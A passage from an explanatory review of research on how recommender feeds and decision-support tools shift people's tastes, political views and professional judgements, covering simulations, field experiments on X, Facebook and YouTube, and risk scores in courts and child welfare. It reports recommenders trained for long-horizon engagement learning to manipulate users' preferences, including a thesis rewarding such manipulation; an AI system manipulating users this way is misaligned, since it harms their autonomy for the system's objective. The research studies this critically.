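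In that comparison, the long-horizon recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained others entirely inside the learned model of users. With these recommenders, the penalty reduced engagement by only 14% and again kept the value measured by users' original tastes high. The learned model overestimated the total of the three values for the unpenalised recommenders, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. But its estimates were still far higher for the penalised recommenders, so a platform could have used the difference as a warning.

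Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would gain from shifting users' tastes, and they say not all real settings will be like this. Their method also depends on the assumed rule linking tastes to choices. A wrong rule would distort the estimates, but in their tests it also made users' choices harder to predict, so a real platform could notice the problem.

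### Later theory, and evidence from real people

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and co-authors extended the problem from recommenders to AI systems in general, including chatbots trained on human feedback. The standard mathematical model of a decision-making system scores outcomes with a fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function can change, including through the system's own actions, so the same event can score well by a person's old tastes and badly by the new ones. They compared eight definitions of serving such a person well and found that all of them may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

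*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses one of the cautious definitions, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of tastes the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that it would often be the recommended course in real situations.

Users may be able to protect themselves by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who do this once they notice that their opinions have drifted. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and each new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, the opinions of their social circle and, if they clicked, the recommended content. A version without a social circle uses the person's current opinion instead. Suppose that, in this version, a reader starts at 0, the platform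 always recommends content at 1, and the weights are 0.5 for her original opinion, 0.3 for her current one and 0.2 for the content. Her opinion settles at about 0.29 if she clicks every time, and returns to 0 if she stops clicking.

The return to 0 is an assumption of the model, based on the psychological theory that people revert to a baseline after a temporary change. The strategy also has drawbacks. The reader has to remember her original view, and when the recommendations and the opinions around her are far enough from it, her chance of clicking falls towards zero, so she protects her opinion by more or less giving up on the recommendations.

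A platform could also shift opinions on purpose. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained recommenders with rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate simulated users. Sparr does not claim that platforms do this now, or that current methods would make it possible.

These results about what recommenders learn, from Krueger and colleagues to Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, all come from mathematics or simulated users. They show that long-horizon training can produce strategies that shift users' tastes if those tastes respond to exposure in certain ways, but they cannot show how much real tastes respond or whether any deployed recommender has learned such a strategy. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

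Experiments with real people provide evidence of a smaller effect. In experiments that Gediminas Adomavicius and co-authors published in 2013, people shifted their own ratings towards those that a recommender displayed as its predictions. This is a form of anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen influences their own estimate.

Anchoring can distort the data a recommender learns from. Suppose that a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the platform displays a prediction of four and she gives it three and a half. The prediction was off by a full star, but the platform records an error of only half a star, and its next model overestimates how much she likes such films. But a rating only reports a taste, and the viewer may have enjoyed the film exactly as much as she would have without seeing the prediction. The experiments are therefore good evidence that displayed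 predictions can contaminate a platform's data, but weaker evidence that they change what people want. Field experiments are needed to test whether any change in attitudes lasts.

### When a shift is objectionable

Few people would want a feed that kept their tastes fixed, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want one either. Anyone who criticizes recommenders for changing preferences therefore needs a standard for distinguishing acceptable changes, such as coming to love opera, from harmful ones, such as developing a taste for outrage.

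The simplest standard is what the person would have wanted without the recommender. Nobody can observe this, and there is no neutral feed to use instead. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely, but no such person exists, so they settle for random lists. In their simulation, however, random lists also moved tastes, in the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommenders. On a real platform, a random list would contain a lot of whatever people upload most. Without any feed, friends, advertisers or a rival app would have filled some of the person's time. Kanwal and Tran add that a life without interference may be a poor standard for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

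Kanwal and Tran would instead limit the size of the shift. They compare a person's expected tastes under the system with those under a chosen baseline, which could be minimal intervention for a feed or a human tutor for a teaching program. The gap between the two must satisfy two limits:

- the sum of the gaps over all time steps ≤ *B*, the influence budget
- the gap at each time step ≤ δ, a fixed cap

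In the earlier example, we can measure taste by the chance of a click on narrow content, with varied content as the baseline. The gap from the baseline then grows from 0 at the first showing to 0.5 at the sixth and stays there, so the ten gaps add up to 3.5. A limit of 2 on that total would rule out the long-horizon strategy.

The main difficulty is deciding who sets the budget. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the measure of distance or either limit, all of which determine what the rule allows. A strict budget would stop a music service from making anyone a jazz fan, while a generous one would permit almost anything. They report no experiment that might help in choosing these settings.

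The formulas also need some corrections. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits how far tastes are from the baseline at any moment, however quickly they got there. And because the gap compares averages, a platform that calculated it across all its users could push half of them to the left and half to the right without using any of its budget. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained did roughly that. Measuring the gap separately for each user would help.

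Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses authenticity as a standard for judging changes in what people want. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Brown distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another video, from second-order desires, which are about what a person wants to want. In one important sense, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, so a shift in desires is objectionable if it leaves them acting on desires they would not endorse. Brown connects this with Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's account of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities for the manipulator's ends. An advertiser who targets teenagers when they feel worthless would be a clear case.

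Clicking on something does not reliably show that a person endorses wanting it, just as finishing a bowl of potato chips does not. Brown cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them into the final weeks without being paid to. This suggests that many people use their phones more than they would endorse, though it does not show that a feed created the desire to do so.

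Some people welcome a recommender's influence. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably not have asked for these recommendations. Brown concedes that giving users more control over their feeds could prevent such discoveries, and suggests that the controls should also show users whom the software considers similar to them.

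A user who isn't told why a system recommends something may draw the wrong conclusion. In one of Brown's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives, but the software was mainly responding to her neighbourhood.

The main difficulty with endorsement is deciding when to ask for it. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this standard in their framework, and they judge the whole course of events by the person's final tastes. A system that changed those tastes thoroughly enough would always pass, since someone a feed has turned into a zealot will probably approve of zealotry. Judging by the person's earlier tastes would instead condemn many changes that people are later glad of, including much education. Brown's account has the same problem.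 Brown accepts that people form their second-order desires partly through advice and recommendations, so a feed can shape both a desire and the standard by which the person judges it.

Asking people how they feel about a change in their preferences, both before and after it happens, would settle the easier cases. A change is hard to object to if the person would have welcomed it in advance and still does, and hard to defend if they reject it both times. The hard cases are people who would have refused the change but are now glad of it. For them, how the change came about probably matters most. An influence that would have worked just as well if the platform had explained it is easier to accept than one that worked only because nobody noticed it.

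## What experiments on live platforms have measured

Simulated users respond to a feed exactly as their programmers specify. To learn how much a feed changes real people, researchers need to know what they would have watched, followed or believed with a different feed, which nobody can observe directly.

Counting clicks on recommendations is a poor substitute for running an experiment. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended winter hat and clicks on it. A simple count includes that click in the recommender's effect, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had suggested that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue, which probably overstates their real effect, possibly by a lot.

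### Five ways to study a feed

| Method | What the researchers do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised feed setting | Assign people by lot to one of the feeds a platform already offers | How the platform's real ranking affects behaviour and attitudes | Any ranking the platform doesn't offer |
| Browser-extension re-ranking | Reorder the posts on a participant's computer before they appear | How a ranking that no platform uses would affect people | Phone apps, and posts the platform never sent to that computer |
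| Automated test accounts | Let software watch videos by a fixed rule and record the recommendations | What the recommender offers after a given viewing history | Any change in a person's mind |
| Data donation | Ask people for records of what they saw, clicked or followed | What real feeds contain | What the same people would have seen otherwise, and everyone who refuses |
| Test run with the platform | Have the company change the feeds of participants | Effects in very large samples, with exact records of use | Whatever the company won't allow |

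Assigning people to feeds at random makes the groups alike on average in everything but the feed, including traits that nobody measured. If the groups differ afterwards, either the feed or chance caused the difference. Donated data can't support that inference without a randomised comparison, but it can help explain the comparison's results, so many studies combine the two.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

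*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. X let its users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys at the start and end of the experiment.

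Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, some switched to the ranked feed and the rest stayed, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed shows the effect of turning it off.

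| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
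| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on raised the share of people's priorities that were Republican ones, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.7 to 8.7. The 4.7 points are the average change in each person's share, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A combined index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. That is a small effect, though it was measured over only seven weeks.

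Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on any of these outcomes. The group that turned it off was three times as large as the group that turned it on, so a shortage of participants can't explain the difference. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party, usually measured by how much more warmly people feel towards their own side).

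The researchers also paid participants extra to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed, and 784 did so before the experiment. A language model labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones. After allowing for differences between users, they found conservative posts about 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, and posts from political activists 27% more common. Elon Musk may not have caused the conservative tilt, since Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that Twitter's algorithm had favoured right-wing content since its introduction in 2016, long before he bought the company.

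Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between the two switches to the accounts people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. This also changed their chronological "Following" feed, where by the end of the seven weeks the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. If people who had used the ranked feed for years already followed such accounts, they would keep seeing those accounts' posts after turning it off. This is the loop between tastes and data from the earlier simulations, but it runs through a list of followed accounts that the user can read and edit.

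The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm, perhaps because they care more about controlling what they see. They were slightly older and better educated than the others and used X more. The results changed little when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such traits, but reweighting can't adjust for personality traits they didn't measure.

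Nature Asia's press release for the paper, *Social sciences* (2026), goes further and says that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment didn't test that, because it never switched anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back. The claim is an inference from two separate groups of people.

The effect also seems limited mostly to Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample is too small to compare the parties reliably. Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), interprets the shift as a by-product of ranking by engagement. He argues that the algorithm promotes whatever political content engages people most, which happened to be conservative in America in 2023 but might come from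 another side elsewhere.

The algorithm's effect on engagement may depend on timing too. The engagement index rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm came on. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates the reverse change, to a chronological feed, and finds that engagement would have risen in about a third of the months studied. The simulation counts a user as a follower of anyone they retweeted in the previous month. This is a rough stand-in, since people follow many accounts they never retweet, but the finding is still a reason not to treat seven weeks in one summer as typical.

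### Correcting for people who used the other feed

About 15% of the participants said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time. The results above still count everyone under their assigned feed, because people who ignore instructions may differ from people who follow them, and dropping these participants would undo the random assignment. This means the results understate the effect of actually using the feed.

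A simple formula corrects for this:

effect among compliers = difference in outcome between the groups ÷ difference in the share of each group that used the algorithm

If 85% of each group complied and the rest used the other feed, then 85% of the people assigned to the algorithm used it, as did 15% of those assigned to the chronological feed. The difference in exposure is 70 percentage points, and 4.7 ÷ 0.70 is about 6.7.

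In this example, 70% of people use whichever feed the researchers assign (the compliers), 15% use the algorithmic feed regardless and 15% use the chronological feed regardless. The 30% who ignore the assignment would do the same in either group, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups. The whole 4.7-point difference must therefore come from the compliers, which makes the average effect among them 4.7 / 0.7, or about 6.7 points.

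The correction increases the uncertainty along with the estimate. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.70 widens it from 0.7 to 8.7 to 1.0 to 12.4. The result also depends on the compliance figure. Gauthier and colleagues could see which feed was in use among participants who ran the browser extension, and 89% of them had complied. Using that figure would lower the corrected effect to about 6.0. The formula assumes that the assignment changed people's views only through the feed they used, and that nobody deliberately did the opposite of what they were asked. Gauthier and colleagues made a similar correction by regression and describe the results as very similar to the uncorrected ones.

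### Why Facebook's experiment found nothing

The best-known earlier experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta, the owner of both platforms, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

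Two other changes to Meta's feeds also did not reduce polarised opinions, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread. One experiment showed people less from politically like-minded sources, and another showed them fewer reshared posts.

These results and the one from X can both be right. The chronological-feed experiment only turned an algorithm off, and turning X's algorithm off had no effect either. If a ranked feed influences people largely by introducing them to accounts they go on following, turning it off later would leave much of that influence in place. Experiments in which people gave up Facebook fit this explanation, since they also cut people off from the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation. Another, from 2020, reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the result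 missed the significance threshold that its researchers had set in advance. These experiments are only weak support, because giving up Facebook also removes other things, such as contact with friends, advertisements and a pastime.

The platforms may also differ. X is unusually political, and its algorithm in 2023 favoured one side. Testing this directly would mean turning on Facebook's algorithm for people who had never used it, but such people may now be hard to find. Gauthier and colleagues say the effect of turning on an algorithm needs testing on other platforms.

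Some critics distrust the Meta studies because the company was a partner in them. Gauthier and colleagues avoided that problem by working independently of X, but they had a smaller sample and relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they used. They also had no protection against unannounced changes to X's algorithm midway through the study.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

Comparing two existing feeds can't show whether a better one is possible. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to build their own version of X's feed. *Science* published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

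When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model identified the political posts and checked each one for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The server then moved hostile posts down the feed or, in a parallel experiment, inserted extra ones from other participants' feeds. This process delayed the feed's first load by about three seconds. Control groups had the same delay but saw the feed in X's own order.

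The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three served as a baseline. The 1,256 people who finished rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees:

| | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (727 people, including controls) | −91% | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) |
| More hostile posts (529 people, including controls) | +23% | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |

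The two effects are about the same size, although one treatment changed exposure four times as much as the other. Adding hostile posts may do more harm than removing them does good, but this is uncertain because both intervals are wide and nearly reach zero. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, so they were probably brief.

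Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they shaped their answers to please the researchers. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

Piccardi and colleagues equate a shift of this size with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison is fair, but it makes a two-degree shift on a 100-degree scale sound larger than it is. *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, Scimex's press release about the published paper, notes that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

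This result is compatible with the finding that X's own algorithm leaves affective polarisation unchanged, because removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts alters a feed far more selectively than switching between X's two settings. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a feed can make people more or less hostile, while Gauthier and colleagues detected no such effect from the feed X ran in 2023.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 election. They invited other researchers to propose rankings, and expert judges assessed the entries. They then assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage.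 A third showed posts that defied political stereotypes, a fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both parties, and the fifth added items from credible news outlets.

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but Piccardi's figure covers only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 came from people cooling towards their own. When both effects are measured the same way, the one in Stray and colleagues' study, which was later and longer, is smaller.

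Two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect individually: one added news, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage. Adding news did not increase people's knowledge of the news, and participants who got it reported worse experiences on the platforms. Three of the ten main outcomes that the researchers had named in advance changed. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and mental health were among those that did not. On average, the new rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. Given the increase on X, it cannot be assumed that every platform already uses the ranking that keeps people active longest.

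Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, which supports comparing the groups, but people who keep a research extension on their computers for months may not be typical users.

Piccardi and colleagues have released their tool's code, according to the University of Washington's *study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026), so other groups can now repeat this kind of test.

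### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

A filter bubble is a feed that shows people only what they already agree with. A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that grow steadily more extreme. Both ideas became popular well before anyone had tested them properly, and the evidence for them is fairly weak.

In the X experiment, conservative posts made up a slightly larger share of the political posts Democrats saw in the ranked feed (9.3%) than in the chronological feed (5.4%). For Republicans and independents, the share was 54.2% in the ranked feed and 52.4% in the chronological feed. Democrats saw far more posts from their own side, but the accounts they had chosen to follow already leaned that way.

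Showing people more opposing views doesn't reliably reduce polarisation. Stray and colleagues describe a field experiment by Ro'ee Levy in which people subscribed to news outlets they disagreed with. This reduced polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations, and Bail and co-authors found in their experiments that exposure to opposing views can increase it.

The rabbit-hole claim mostly concerns YouTube. Li and Gao note that Ribeiro and co-authors (2020) traced paths through recommended channels to radical material. This doesn't establish that people take those paths or that YouTube pushes them to. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) explain why the usual methods hadn't settled these questions in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Test accounts that follow every recommendation do receive politically slanted videos, but a real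 person who ignored recommendations might have watched something just as slanted. Records of real viewing show no average drift towards radical videos, but they don't show which videos YouTube recommended or what people would have watched without its suggestions.

Their solution was to make copies of real viewers. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. The test then ran in steps:

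1. Four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos in the order the real person watched them, so YouTube has the same information about each account.
2. One account goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three follow YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos. One always plays the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar and one picks at random from the homepage.
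4. The researchers score every video by the political leaning of its channel and compare the four paths.

The accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The recommended videos did not become more extreme as the accounts watched more of them.

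Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the real path and the automated one the user's "preference". This may overstate the user's role, because the real viewers also saw YouTube's recommendations and may have found some of the far-right videos they watched that way. If one sidebar suggestion in 30 is extreme and a viewer always picks it, an account that picks at random will nearly always miss it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that YouTube did not push passive viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence about what committed viewers would have watched without recommendations.

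The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adapts when someone's viewing habits change. Accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar had almost stopped suggesting far-right channels, whether the earlier history was 30 videos long or 120. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long history, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist ones.

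These results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm. The company says it cut the viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation that came from recommendations by 50–70%. Earlier complaints may have been accurate, but nobody can rebuild the old system to check. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which could have affected the recommendations.

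Tests of persuasion need human participants, because automated accounts have no opinions to change. Liu and co-authors ran such tests with filter-bubble recommendations and found, according to the title of their 2025 paper, that short-term exposure "has limited polarization effects". Stray and colleagues group this study with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to people's own feeds. Still, the result makes it less likely that a few sessions with a one-sided recommender will radicalise an ordinary viewer.

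### What nobody has measured

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, and many people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. A seven-week effect can't simply be scaled up to ten years, because it may level off. In the X experiment, people who had just spent seven weeks on the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had been on it all along (42.5% against 43.3% for Republican priorities). This weakly suggests that the effect levels off, but people weren't randomly assigned to those two groups. Celia Díaz Catalán, another expert at Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the effect could also grow or fade with time, and that the study included nobody new to X.

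Minors are also missing from these experiments. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues recruited only adults, and participants in the X experiment were about 50 on average. Teenagers may be easier to influence because their political views are less settled, or harder because they pay less attention to politics, but these experiments can't show which. They also provide little evidence about short-video apps such as TikTok, and the re-ranking studies couldn't include use on phones, where most people use social media.

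Effects on whole networks are even harder to measure. Each experiment changed the feeds of only some participants, and everyone else kept posting as before. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, politicians, journalists and other prominent accounts would probably adapt to whatever the new ranking rewarded, and their followers would see different posts. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits of their rankings. It might, but people who post for attention could also learn to fake a constructive tone.

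Comparing two groups of users also misses any effect that reaches both. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo who also commented on the X study, notes that journalists and political leaders are heavy users of X and carry what happens there into newspapers and parliamentary debates. If the algorithm changes what they talk about, it influences people on the chronological feed and people who have never opened X, and comparing the two groups won't reveal this. To measure it, researchers would have to randomise whole communities or countries instead of individual users, which they could hardly do without the platform's help.

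## How decision-support tools move professional judgement

Judges, doctors and social workers who use decision-support tools usually have training, other evidence and an obligation to explain their decisions, which should make them harder to steer than someone scrolling through a feed. Researchers can also often test whether a tool's influence made these decisions better or worse, because a question such as whether a scan shows a tumour has a correct answer, while the choice of which video to watch does not.

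### One call to a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool to help them decide which calls to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how it works. The software uses county records about the people named in a call, such as earlier welfare cases and contact with the criminal justice system. For each child, it estimates the chance of another call and the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. It converts these into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, the worker can still close the case if a supervisor agrees.

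Suppose that a neighbour reports two young children who are often alone at night. The worker privately puts the risk at 10 out of 20, and then the tool shows 18. Her own estimate will probably rise. Part of the rise may be reasonable, since the software has used records she hasn't read, and part may be anchoring, the same effect that moved film ratings towards displayed predictions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists a common measure of the total movement, called the weight of advice:

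weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If she ends at 12, the weight is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its number.

The score may also change how much other evidence she looks for. The county's system holds hundreds of data items, and the tool exists partly to spare her from reading them all. If she stops at the score, she will miss whatever it leaves out or gets wrong. Even if she reads on, she may do so selectively. A worker who already suspected the parents can treat the 18 as confirmation, while one who thought the neighbour was exaggerating can dismiss it. Selective agreement can harm a group even if the tool treats everyone alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants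 than for white ones.

Heavy workloads make all of this worse. When other calls are waiting, checking the records for one leaves staff less time for other children. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance.

Overriding the tool is also harder and riskier for her than following it. She can open an investigation without approval, but she needs a supervisor's approval to close this case. If she closes it and a child is later hurt, the file will show that she overruled a score of 18. This could change her decision even if she thinks the score is worthless, so frequent agreement with a tool doesn't prove that professionals trust it.

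### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the professional overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a hotline worker closes a dangerous case with a low score of 3. In a commission error, the professional acts on a false alarm, as when the worker investigates a safe family because of a high score of 19.

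A professional who follows a tool's wrong advice shows automation bias only if they neglected available evidence. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and nothing in the file suggests that this case is an exception, following it is sensible, even though it will sometimes turn out badly.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice, even when it is good, often after seeing the software make a mistake. In some experiments, people knowingly gave up accuracy for a little control over the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias comes largely from cockpits, medical diagnosis and similar work, where the truth already exists and somebody could in principle find it. Algorithm aversion shows up mostly in forecasting, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. The findings may therefore differ partly because the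 tasks do.

### Two measures of reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people agree with a tool, but this number says very little. Two competent doctors who never spoke would agree on most patients. In 2023 Schemmer and co-authors proposed looking only at cases where the person and the tool disagree at first. The person answers, sees the advice and answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their two definitions, which in words are:

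- relative AI reliance = the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person changes to the correct answer
- relative self-reliance = the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the correct answer

Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which a professional and a tool disagree.

| | Tool right, person wrong at first | Person right at first, tool wrong |
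|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 40 |
| Person switches to the tool's answer | 45 | 20 |
| Person keeps the first answer | 15 | 20 |
| Correct final answers | 45 | 20 |

Relative AI reliance is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. With the tool's help, the person gets 65 answers right, compared with 60 for the tool alone and 40 for the person alone.

That is a modest success, and it depends on choosing when to switch. The person switched in 65 of the 100 cases. Switching in 65 random cases would give an average of 39 correct answers from the first column and 14 from the second, a total of 53, which is worse than always following the tool. When switching is random, the two measures add up to about 100%, whatever the rate of switching. Here they add up to 125%, so this person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

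The same person would do worse than a more accurate tool. Suppose the tool were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, and the person still followed it in 75% of the cases where it was right and overruled it in 50% of the cases where it was wrong. The person would get 60 + 10 = 70 answers right, against 80 for the tool alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found this pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content.

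An older measure of over-reliance counts every case in which a person ends up sharing the tool's wrong answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, shows that this can mislead because it includes people who had the same wrong answer before they saw any advice. Newer measures avoid this problem but need a recorded first answer. In practice, professionals often see the score before they have made up their minds, and having to commit to an answer first may itself change how people respond. Some researchers test for this effect by having only some participants write down a provisional answer. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) set out to make this comparison with risk scores.

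The participants are a bigger problem. In 20 of the 22 experiments they were novices, mostly members of the public or people recruited online for small payments, and seven used a simulated AI. A crowd worker who follows bad advice about an imaginary defendant risks little. The evidence from real institutions therefore deserves more weight, although no court or hotline routinely records what its staff would have decided before they saw the score.

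### Pretrial risk scores

Experiments with lay people gave early reasons for concern. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) studied how online participants respond to pretrial risk assessments. Participants who saw the software's prediction still predicted less accurately than the software did alone, and they couldn't judge its accuracy or their own. They also used the advice unevenly, in ways that raised their risk predictions for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. In another laboratory study, by Grgić-Hlača and co-authors, participants changed their prediction after seeing the advice in only 7% of cases.

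The strongest evidence from a working court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial there as the first known randomised field trial of algorithmic risk scores with real judicial decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners received the Public Safety Assessment, the score sheet also used in New Jersey, in a random half of first hearings. They chose between a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying, and cash bail. The sheet came with a recommendation for one of the two.

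Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The software produced a recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the commissioner's decision even when the commissioner had not seen it. The first two rows of percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Commissioner did not see the recommendation | Commissioner saw it |
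|---|---|---|
| Imposed cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Gave a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Agreed with the tool overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. The share of people on cash bail was about 25% in both groups, so the tool affected who had to pay more than it affected the number of people who had to.

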